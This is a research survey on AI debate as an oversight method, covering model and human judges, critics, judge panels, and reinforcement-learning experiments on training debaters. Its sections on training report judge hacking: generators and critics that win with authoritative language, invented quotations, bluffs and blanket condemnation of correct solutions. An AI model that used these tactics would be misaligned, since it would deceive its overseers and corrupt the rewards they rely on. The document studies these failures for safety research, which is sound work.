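Carro and colleagues studied model judges that start out wrong by using the system prompt to give each model either a true or a false general belief about the subject. Debate made all five larger commercial models more accurate when they had a true belief, but often failed to correct them when they had a false one. The three small open models became less accurate after debate even when they had a true belief.

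| Judge | Accuracy with a true belief | Accuracy with a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% to 99.5% | 16.7% to 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% to 93.4% | 13.1% to 8.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% to 100% | 6.1% to 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% to 94.9% | 17.7% to 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% to 100% | 3.5% to 20.2% |

GPT-5.2 moved sharply towards whichever belief the prompt had given it. Claude's shifts in the table are small enough to be chance. But when the final question was about a different part of the same subject, Claude's accuracy rose from 88.9% to 96.5% with a true belief and fell from 14.7% to 5.6% with a false one. Both changes were statistically significant, though without correction for multiple tests.

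These judges may be picking out the arguments that fit what they already believe, as people often do, but a simpler explanation is that they were following instructions. Without an implanted belief, GPT-5.2 chose correctly after 90% of the debates, so it could usually tell which side was true. The prompt included instructions to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have seen these instructions as conflicting. A model that chose the false answer may just have been staying in character, as models playing historical figures did.

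People with false beliefs responded differently. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44% after a debate, although this change was not significant by itself. So a model with an implanted belief may be a poor substitute for a prejudiced person.

Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude. With a single adviser that was wrong half the time, Claude's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it started with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it started with a false one. Claude often deferred to the adviser, whatever it had been told to believe. When it heard both sides, one of them always supported its initial belief, and it tended to keep that belief.

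### Panels of judges

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better. Carro and colleagues sorted their human participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%.

Simple arithmetic predicts roughly this result. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. But if the debate leaves individual judges worse than chance, voting lowers accuracy further. Three judges who are each right 45% of the time produce a correct majority only about 43% of the time.

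Discussion helped people less than voting did. When small groups talked about a debate for 3 to 10 minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The model panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with implanted beliefs. Most judges held the true belief in half of the panels and the false belief in the other half. Three-judge panels voted correctly 95% of the time when most judges held the true belief and 12% when most held the false one, for an average of 54%. That average mostly reflects how the researchers composed the panels, so adding judges could not change it much. Seven-judge panels averaged 56%.

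When the copies discussed the debate in panels of three, the judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Requiring consensus also lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, but the researchers counted as wrong the 4% of panels that never agreed, which could account for most of the drop.

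Carro and colleagues see weak evidence that false views were more persuasive in these discussions. When only one judge on a panel held the true belief, that judge gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in holding the false belief switched to the correct answer 17.7% of the time. The difference was not significant after correction, and it reversed in panels that mixed five different models. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in those panels also had different demographic personas, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or personas helped.

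### Why two studies of model judges disagree

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports much better results for model judges. The researchers gave GPT-4o judges personas that matched the demographics and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. All the judges did better after debate than after consultancy. The researchers also tested model judges on claims about climate change to see whether the results held beyond COVID-19.

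The conflict with Carro and colleagues comes partly from what debate is compared with. The COVID-19 results for model judges compare debate with consultancy, not with the judge answering alone. Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time by itself, 79% after debate and 77% after consultancy. Debate beat consultancy there too, though the difference was not statistically significant, but the judge was most accurate alone.

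The reference sources probably account for much of the rest. In the COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o argued before a judge that was also GPT-4o, so the debaters had no advantage in ability, but they could cite evidence that the judge had not seen. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no such sources, and their judges already had most of the facts. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief.

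The two studies also gave their judges different kinds of belief. A persona's general distrust of vaccines doesn't imply that a particular claim about masks is true or false, whereas Carro and colleagues built their false beliefs so that the false answer followed from them. Before the debate, the models' answers matched their implanted beliefs 87% of the time, while people's answers matched their own beliefs 67% of the time.

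It isn't clear why a persona would make GPT-4o more accurate, and it didn't make the model judge more like the person it was imitating. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the matching human judges 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. A human judge and a persona judge with these accuracy rates would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated.

Other evidence suggests that models are imperfect substitutes for human judges. *Debatable Intelligence*, by Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, compared how models and people rated more than 600 debate speeches. Larger models approximated individual people's ratings in some respects, but their overall judging behaviour differed substantially from that of people.

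The persona experiment is also relevant to flattery. Telling the debaters what the judge believed did not visibly reduce the judge's accuracy. However, both debaters received the same information, so any benefit to the dishonest side may have cancelled out.

### Checking a critic or copying it

Elasky and colleagues studied how judges use a speech when nothing is hidden from them. A strong model, the proposer, proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of the same model, the critic, then chose whether to agree with the solution and explained why. A weaker judge decided whether the solution was right, and an automatic test supplied the true answer. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles.

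The first three columns of figures below follow from the error rates the paper reports. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking in the debates it judged correctly.

| Debaters and judge | Critic right | Judge right after consultancy | Judge right after debate | Correct debate verdicts with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 89% | 81% | 88% | 98% |
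| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 91% | 81% | 92% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 78% | 70% | 81% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B (code) | 80% | 82% | 83% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B (code) | 76% | 76% | 78% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges, mostly by stopping them from endorsing wrong solutions, but made no clear difference to the last two. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the first three pairings but not in the others. The critic had to tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could from the solution alone. The judge also had to check the claims in the critic's speech rather than summarise them as testimony. Because there were only five pairings, the researchers present this as a hypothesis, and stronger models may simply meet both conditions more often.

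One programming problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below a minimum, but it set that minimum too low. The Qwen judge missed the error when given only the solution. The critic then pointed out that a tree with n nodes must have a total of at least 2n − 1. The judge worked through this for three nodes, got a minimum of 5, and found that the program accepted an impossible total.

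The gpt-oss judge did much worse on a problem about blocking points on a grid. The critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was 0. For that input, the program prints 4 instead of 1. The judge made a table in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge declared it correct with 99% confidence.

Judges that check their work can also make things up. On another problem, both debaters correctly agreed that a program worked, but the Qwen judge overruled them. The judge described a bug that an earlier line already prevented.

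In the first three pairings, the judge's accuracy after debate was very close to the critic's. The Qwen judge would have done about a point better by always copying the critic. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post revised in June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report the judge's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies correctly. Recall fell from 0.903 when the critic was right to 0.564 when the critic was wrong for the gpt-oss judge, and from 0.875 to 0.466 for the stronger Qwen judge.

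The post concludes that the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, which reports that the Qwen judge did its own checking in 98% of its correct debate verdicts. Part of the explanation may be that critics tend to fail on hard problems, which the judge would also find hard. The 98% figure also leaves out the judge's wrong verdicts, where a failure to check would matter most, and it relies on Claude Opus's assessment of transcripts, with no human assessment for comparison. So the judges may have checked the critic's true claims but been unable to tell when its claims were false.

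### What a critic's choice of side tells the judge

This critic was free to agree, so its stance alone was evidence. The Qwen critic objected to 73% of the wrong programs and 5% of the right ones, so an objection was about 15 times as likely if the program was wrong. About 26% of all the programs were wrong, compared with 85% of those the critic objected to. If a critic were assigned to object, the mere fact that it objected would not be evidence that the program was wrong. Elasky and colleagues caution that their conditions for when debate helps don't apply cleanly to assigned sides.

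The same caution applies to the result on rebuttals. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening did as well as judges who also read the later exchanges. In the three pairings where debate helped, the two versions led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. The opening is enough if a judge mostly needs to know whether a better-informed model agrees, but replies may matter more when sides are assigned.

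Debate also helped less when the judge was stronger. On the programming problems, debate led consultancy by 14 points on the study's main score when the judge was the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. That judge's prompt told it to distrust the proposer's defence. With a simpler prompt, it did better in consultancy, and debate's lead fell by about half, to 7.3 points. When the 122-billion-parameter model also served as the judge, the lead was 3.3 points with the original prompt and a statistically insignificant 1.9 points with the simpler one. Scores after debate hardly changed across these versions. Debate seems to have given the smaller judge access to the larger model's assessment, which the larger judge didn't need.

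The post also covers mathematics problems, where the benefit of debate again depends on the baseline. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after debate, 0.682 after consultancy, and 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution. Debate avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence but did not improve on the judge's own reading.

### Faulty answer keys

All these scores depend on the researchers knowing the right answer. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that judges wrongly endorsed solutions at a rate of 90% after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced the difference to errors in the tasks and their tests. One task required a series of dates that included both endpoints, so January 1 to January 10 should have given ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that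 returned ten, and the judge endorsed them, but they failed the test.

An automated review flagged at least one problem in 57% of the tasks. Such problems are especially harmful to debate because a critic can win by correctly predicting that a good program will fail a bad test. Training on these verdicts would reward the critic for predicting the test's mistakes.

### The dispute over macro-F1

Elasky and colleagues mainly score judges by *macro-F1*, which a commenter on their post objected might favor debate. For right solutions, F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the right solutions the judge endorses, FP the wrong ones it endorses and FN the right ones it rejects. Macro-F1 averages this with the corresponding score for wrong solutions. The researchers chose macro-F1 because a judge can get high accuracy just by agreeing with a strong proposer. A judge that endorsed every puzzle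 solution from Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

The commenter pointed out that macro-F1 also rewards judges for balancing their verdicts, even if they are guessing. If half of all solutions are right, a judge that endorses half of them at random scores 0.50, while one that endorses 90% at random scores about 0.40. Judges agree with the proposer more often in consultancy, so macro-F1 could make consultancy look worse than it is.

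In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated how much of the lead this could explain for the stronger Qwen pairing on code. The judge endorsed 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges who endorsed solutions at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference that accounts for about 1 point of the 14-point lead.

They also reported that debate raised plain accuracy for this pairing by 7.6 points and balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on right and wrong solutions, by 14.3 points. A judge that guesses gets 50% on balanced accuracy no matter how often it endorses solutions, so the gain is real. Its size depends on how much weight one gives to catching wrong solutions, which were only about a quarter of the total.

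The same commenter objected that a format in which the critic may agree is not adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues accepted that it isn't adversarial and said they want to train models both in this format and in the zero-sum version.

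## What happens when models are trained to win debates

Experimenters only prompted most of the debaters described so far and recorded the verdicts, so the results did not change the models. Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal was to train agents on the results of many debates, using reinforcement learning. A model makes several attempts at the same speech, each attempt receives a numerical reward based on the judge's verdict, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This training strengthens any habit that wins debates, whether or not it leads the judge to the truth.

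Suppose that in the toy model the truth advantage d is 1, and that such a habit, learned in training, makes any case, true or false, seem 2 units stronger. A judge who hears one advocate and keeps the old cut-off accepts 99% of true answers but also 93% of false ones, so accuracy falls from 69% to 53%. If two opposing advocates both learn the habit, its effects cancel and accuracy stays at 76%. If only one of them can use it, and that one defends the truth half the time, accuracy falls to 61%. So an opponent protects the judge from habits that help both debaters equally, but much less from habits that help only one of them.

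### Rewarding both sides of a fixed question

An attempt to train debaters in 2023 failed to make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports a better result in a hidden-text setting. One copy of Llama 3 8B defended the correct answer to a question about a story, and another defended the most tempting wrong answer. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the software played out the debate from each. Each speech's reward was the judge's final confidence in its side, and training made the model more likely to produce the speech with the higher reward.

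The researchers trained a version of GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge, because the standard version agreed 72% of the time with a consultant, a model that argues for an answer without an opponent. Debate training raised the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. When the researchers trained consultants to persuade the judge, the judge became no more accurate.

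Half of this training rewards skilled defence of falsehoods, since a speech for the wrong answer was rewarded more the more confident the judge became in that answer. Arnesen and colleagues expect the training to offset this by also improving the opponent, who has to expose the falsehood. The higher accuracy suggests that training helped the true side more than the false one.

Debate's advantage over consultancy seems to have had little to do with exposing falsehoods. The judge was right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant, and 72% when the researchers averaged its verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer. Accuracy rose to 75% when the judge saw both consultants' speeches together, although neither consultant had seen the other's case. Full debate reached 77%, and debates with only one turn, where nobody could reply, did as well as debates with two. Arnesen and colleagues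 found little evidence that rebuttals affected the verdicts.

After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the hidden story as it had before. The trained consultant mostly repeated itself, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech came from its first. The debaters' methods also worked on a judge they had not trained against. Their win rates with the training judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. That is encouraging, but both judges were OpenAI models of the same generation and may have had the same weaknesses.

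In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) point out that a model cannot learn to give better answers if someone else always chooses the answer it defends. They also object that assigning sides forces one debater to lie. Newer experiments therefore let one model write its own solution and train a second model to attack it.

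### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, run at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards. The debaters were copies of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and worked on competition-style mathematics problems.

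The generator writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a short critique. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It votes eight times, and each side's reward is its share of the votes. If six votes favor the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Training updates the shared model using both rewards but leaves the judge unchanged. The judge could solve 67% of held-out problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that and soon passed it.

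The critic's reward rises only when the judge rejects the solution. This is much the same as telling it to argue that the solution is wrong, though the researchers describe the critic as having no assigned side.

They used the correct answers only to measure the results. For the judge, they calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well its verdicts match the truth on a scale from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (always right). Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85% and its coefficient is 0.63. If it later accepts 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, its accuracy drops only to 72%, but its coefficient drops to 0.20.

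Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the true answers supplied the reward. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on a judge's opinion and training on the truth, though the gain was a modest two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate really had the higher peak, but concede that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

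The critic made a more important difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The generator came to rely on authoritative language and remarks irrelevant to the mathematics. One such trick appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. This would be valuable on questions without known answers, where nobody could tell when to stop training.

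Some of that delay may come from slower learning. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they can't show how long the judge would have lasted if the generator had learned more slowly.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows that a judge can fail when the model it is judging has no opponent, even if the judge is the larger model. Wang trained two small models on grade-school mathematics, in 12 pairings with various judges. In one pairing, the judge went from accepting 57% of held-out answers to accepting 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. One accepted solution correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, an error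 that a critic could have caught just by redoing the sum.

Kenton and colleagues say that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. Wang found that the depth of the hacking depended on how well the judge could initially tell right answers from wrong ones, but notes that 12 pairings are too few to distinguish this explanation from one based on the gap between model and judge.

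### Does the critic's reply matter?

In Arnesen's debates, the judge did nearly as well when it could only compare two cases. Kenton and colleagues also had their judge compare two of the generator's solutions, and rewarded the one it preferred. The generator learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Comparison helped when it revealed hidden evidence, but not when the judge could already see everything.

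The best evidence that replies help comes from a test with a weaker judge. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then often won with bluffs, including invented quotations from the solution. Letting the generator answer the critique made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy nearly to the level debate had reached with the standard judge. The generator's answers included emphatic formatting and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. With the standard judge, the reply brought no benefit.

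Studies disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, using a critic that hadn't learned alongside the generator worked no better than using none. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that an untrained critic was enough. They imitated training by generating up to 20 solutions to a programming problem and keeping the most successful one. Selecting for the judge's approval alone lowered accuracy, but adding an untrained critic prevented this. Optimising the critic as well made no significant difference.

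Their test used only 10 problems, and selecting from a model's existing output, unlike reinforcement learning, can't produce tactics that the model would almost never use. So a fixed critic may be good enough against a generator that picks its best attempt, but fall behind one that keeps learning.

### An honest prompt with an adversarial reward

Kenton and colleagues wrote two prompts for the critic. The first described the critic as an "Honest Broker" with a primary duty to the truth, and told it to confirm a correct solution and to mention only errors that changed the outcome. The second asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If the critic couldn't find a mistake, it was to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking, without suggesting that the solution was correct.

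The researchers found no difference in the behaviour the critics learned under the two prompts. The critics often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when told to be honest. They learned to attack, sometimes by pointing out steps the generator had skipped and sometimes by quibbling over the wording of the problem. Only one of the four debate runs used the second prompt, so the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

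When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but training overrode the instruction because solving the problems earned more reward, and its peak accuracy was about the same as usual. When they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training because that also earned reward.

So in a trained debate, the reward can decide which side a model argues, regardless of the side assigned in the prompt. The reward also changes what a judge can learn from an objection. Elasky and colleagues' untrained critic rarely objected to correct programs, so an objection was itself strong evidence that a program was wrong. But when a critic objects to nearly every program, the judge can learn only from the content of its critiques.

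### Why the critic had to be brief

In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor longer arguments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton published with the paper, adds that accuracy collapsed. The main experiments therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded the limit. At 150 words, the critic was more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the generator's accuracy stayed stable.

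The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the generator has to prepare for every possible attack. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think this may be partly desirable. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney and accept that it may lie, since users will only see the generator's first answer. But a critic that beats every solution is useless for training, because good and bad solutions then get the same reward.

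A subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain, so the word limits can prevent a critic from explaining it. The judge may then accept the solution, and training will reward the mistake. Kenton and colleagues regard judge hacking as the default result of debate training with current models unless something restrains the players. A word limit is a crude restraint because it shortens good critiques as well as bad ones.

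### Better answers and a worse judge

In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the generator became more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge. With a weak judge, training with a critic produced solutions that were more accurate than training without one, but less accurate than training on the true answers. In the longer version of the debate, however, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, sometimes after first appearing to agree with it. Wells and colleagues present these results as an illustration, because each comes from a single random seed and they had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison.

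| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Harder questions from MATH, a public test set | Unpublished competition-style problems |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, in the main experiment |
| Length limit | 768 tokens per output | 50 to 150 words per critique |
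| Accuracy of solutions | Rose | Rose, then levelled off |
| Judge | Rejected more and more correct solutions | Stayed reliable for much longer |

Solutions can improve while the judge gets worse, probably because the algorithm compared each solution's reward with the average reward across eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones, and later accepts only 30% and 10%. It now rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones, so training still favors them. The signal disappears only when the critic wins every time.

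Wells and colleagues blame the hacking on their debate rules, under which the critic always gained from a rejection, never gained from honesty, and had the last word. But the critic in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment had the same advantages, so those advantages can't explain why the two results differ. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the model Wells and colleagues used could already solve and judge most of its problems before training, which would have left it little to learn about mathematics. Wells and colleagues also restricted that model's reasoning, apparently to make room for improvement. The debaters in Kenton and colleagues' experiment were more capable and had harder problems.

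The length limit on critiques is another likely reason. Without it, Kenton and colleagues' critic also overwhelmed the judge, so the two experiments may conflict less than their headline results suggest. Neither team has tested this by running the other team's debates under its own length limit.

Kenton and colleagues tried to train a critic to be honest by using an answer key to reward it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although it learned to judge solutions reasonably well by itself when rewarded for that instead. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its verdict.

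### Errors that a debater can aim for

Using a human judge would not remove the problem. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines styles such as verbosity and professional-sounding jargon in arguments about a mock criminal case. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that the danger lies in *systematic* errors. A debater can't plan around random mistakes, but if the judge is reliably wrong about one kind of claim, the debater can steer the argument towards claims of that kind.

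A judge's average accuracy can therefore be misleading. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of claims and always wrong about the rest. If a debater can choose which of 20 unrelated claims will decide the debate, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that the judge is wrong about at least one of them.

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. They help when jurors' errors are mostly unrelated, but voting can worsen a bias that jurors share.

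Carro and colleagues tested juries partly in response to a related paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata. They acknowledge that their results describe average cases, because their debaters argued statements the researchers had fixed in advance. Assigned sides limit a debater's freedom to aim for a blind spot, because it can pick its arguments but not its conclusion. The UK AISI post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate and offers only partial remedies.

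### Questions without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues knew their judge was failing because software can check the answer to a mathematics problem. On a question such as whether a city should cap rents, rising rewards could mean better arguments or better manipulation, and the experimenter would have no score to tell them apart. Carro and colleagues left politically contested topics out of their experiments for a similar reason. Debate might change people's views on these topics, but that wouldn't show that their judgment had improved.

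Even in mathematics, the measurements covered only final answers, so a solution with flawed reasoning could count as correct. Where there is no clear truth, Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from reasoning that is merely plausible or flattering.

Training a model on checkable questions before using it on contested ones may not avoid the problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses vary little between questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. Habits of persuasion might therefore carry over to contested questions more easily than good reasoning would, though none of these studies tested this.

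Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model, kept out of training, as a substitute for the truth on such questions. That would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not errors that both models share. The researchers knew that debate needed word limits because they saw accuracy collapse without them, but a team training debaters on contested questions would have no accuracy score to check.

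## Debates in which the models choose or change their side

When instructions or rewards make a model object to everything, the judge learns nothing from its objections. One alternative is to let models disagree only when they hold different answers, and to let them change their minds. In earlier psychology studies of people, sincere disagreement usually worked better than assigned disagreement.

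### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth began one such experiment in 1998 and recounts it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants, who all favored a low award in a personal injury case, discussed the compensation by computer in groups of four. They didn't know that the experimenters had written the other members' messages in advance. In some groups everyone agreed. In others, one member argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

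Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more arguments for the position they already held.

One explanation is that people discount an argument if the speaker may not believe it. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by comparing sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew the advocate disagreed with the assigned position, or knew the advocate agreed with it. The group discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and each participant then proposed as many solutions as possible. Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. Devil's advocates did no better when everyone knew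 they believed what they were arguing.

That result is hard to explain as a sensible response to evidence, because in both cases the group read the same arguments and knew that the dissenter held the view. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a role, since that person can't be persuaded to change position.

Neither experiment had a right answer, so they show what made people think more but can't show whether it made them more accurate. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, came closer to studying accuracy by measuring groups' tendency to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start and others didn't, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real differences of opinion reduced this bias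 more than a devil's advocate did.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had 135 three-person groups choose among four options in a hiring case. One option was best, but a group could identify it only by pooling facts that different members held. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong choice hardly ever found it. Groups whose members started with different choices did better, even when none of those choices was right, and better still when one was. They did better mainly because they discussed the case more intensively.

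Assigned dissent can still help. The 2006 paper cites earlier reviews in which devil's advocates improved group decisions. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) found that groups were less likely to persist with a losing investment when they had both real disagreement among their members and a devil's advocate.

### Would the same hold for models?

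People often make poor devil's advocates. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) cites research in which devil's advocates struggled to argue for things they didn't believe, and colleagues disliked them for constantly objecting. Language models have less trouble arguing for positions they don't hold, since Pradhan and colleagues' models argued almost as firmly against their own positions as for them.

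But the scripts in Nemeth's studies were identical, so the difference in results came from how listeners reacted to knowing that someone had been given a role, not from weak arguments. An experimenter can avoid that reaction by not telling the judge how the debaters got their sides. The listeners were also group members who had already taken a position, whereas a debate judge ideally starts without one and hears both cases.

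The benefit in the 2006 hiring study came from people pooling different facts. Two copies of one model that have read the same story have no different facts to pool, so sincere disagreement between them may help less than it does between people.

People may also mind artificial dissent less when it comes from a machine. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) added AI-generated counterarguments to discussions among 96 people in 24 groups. The atmosphere became more flexible and participants were more satisfied, but the study focused on their experience rather than whether they decided correctly.

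### Letting two models settle a disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements that arise naturally. Two strong models answer a multiple-choice question separately and discuss it only if their answers differ. For up to five turns, each model rereads both lines of reasoning, lists the points where they conflict, and says which model argues better on each. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other one, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. The discussion stops when the answers match. A weaker judge then reads the models' positions and gives the final answer.

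The models look for the *crux*, the premise or step that their disagreement depends on. In one example, the task was to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and to pick the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 picked 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o picked 6, which is 3 + 3. The crux was whether any solution has 6 as an intermediate result.

In a fixed-side debate on this puzzle, GPT-4o defended 6 for five rounds. It praised the answer for avoiding fractions and offered 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7 and does not use 6. If it had been free to change its answer, it could have conceded once Claude pointed out the missing number.

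In these fixed-side debates, each model had to keep defending its own first answer. Both procedures therefore started from a sincere disagreement, so comparing them shows more about the effect of letting models change sides than about the effect of sincerity.

The study used 620 questions from three sets: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 academic fields) and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). All the models are much less capable than current ones. The last four columns of the table below show how often each judge was right after a fixed-side debate and after the models tried to resolve their disagreement.

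| Models and questions | Better model's first answer | GPT-4o-mini, debate | GPT-4o-mini, resolution | Gemma-3-4B, debate | Gemma-3-4B, resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude, GPQA | 60.3% | 63.9% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o and Claude, SuperGPQA | 69.3% | 68.3% | 64.7% | 52.0% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o and Claude, HLE | 63.6% | 34.7% | 38.6% | 44.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, GPQA | 65.4% | 69.2% | 77.2% | 46.8% | 74.3% |
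| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, SuperGPQA | 68.1% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 46.2% | 66.7% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, HLE | 61.2% | 32.6% | 58.8% | 41.3% | 62.5% |

On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate. Debate was a weak baseline, though, because one of the two answers was always right and random guessing would have scored 50%. Judges who read the two models' separate arguments, with no exchange between them, scored 57.0%.

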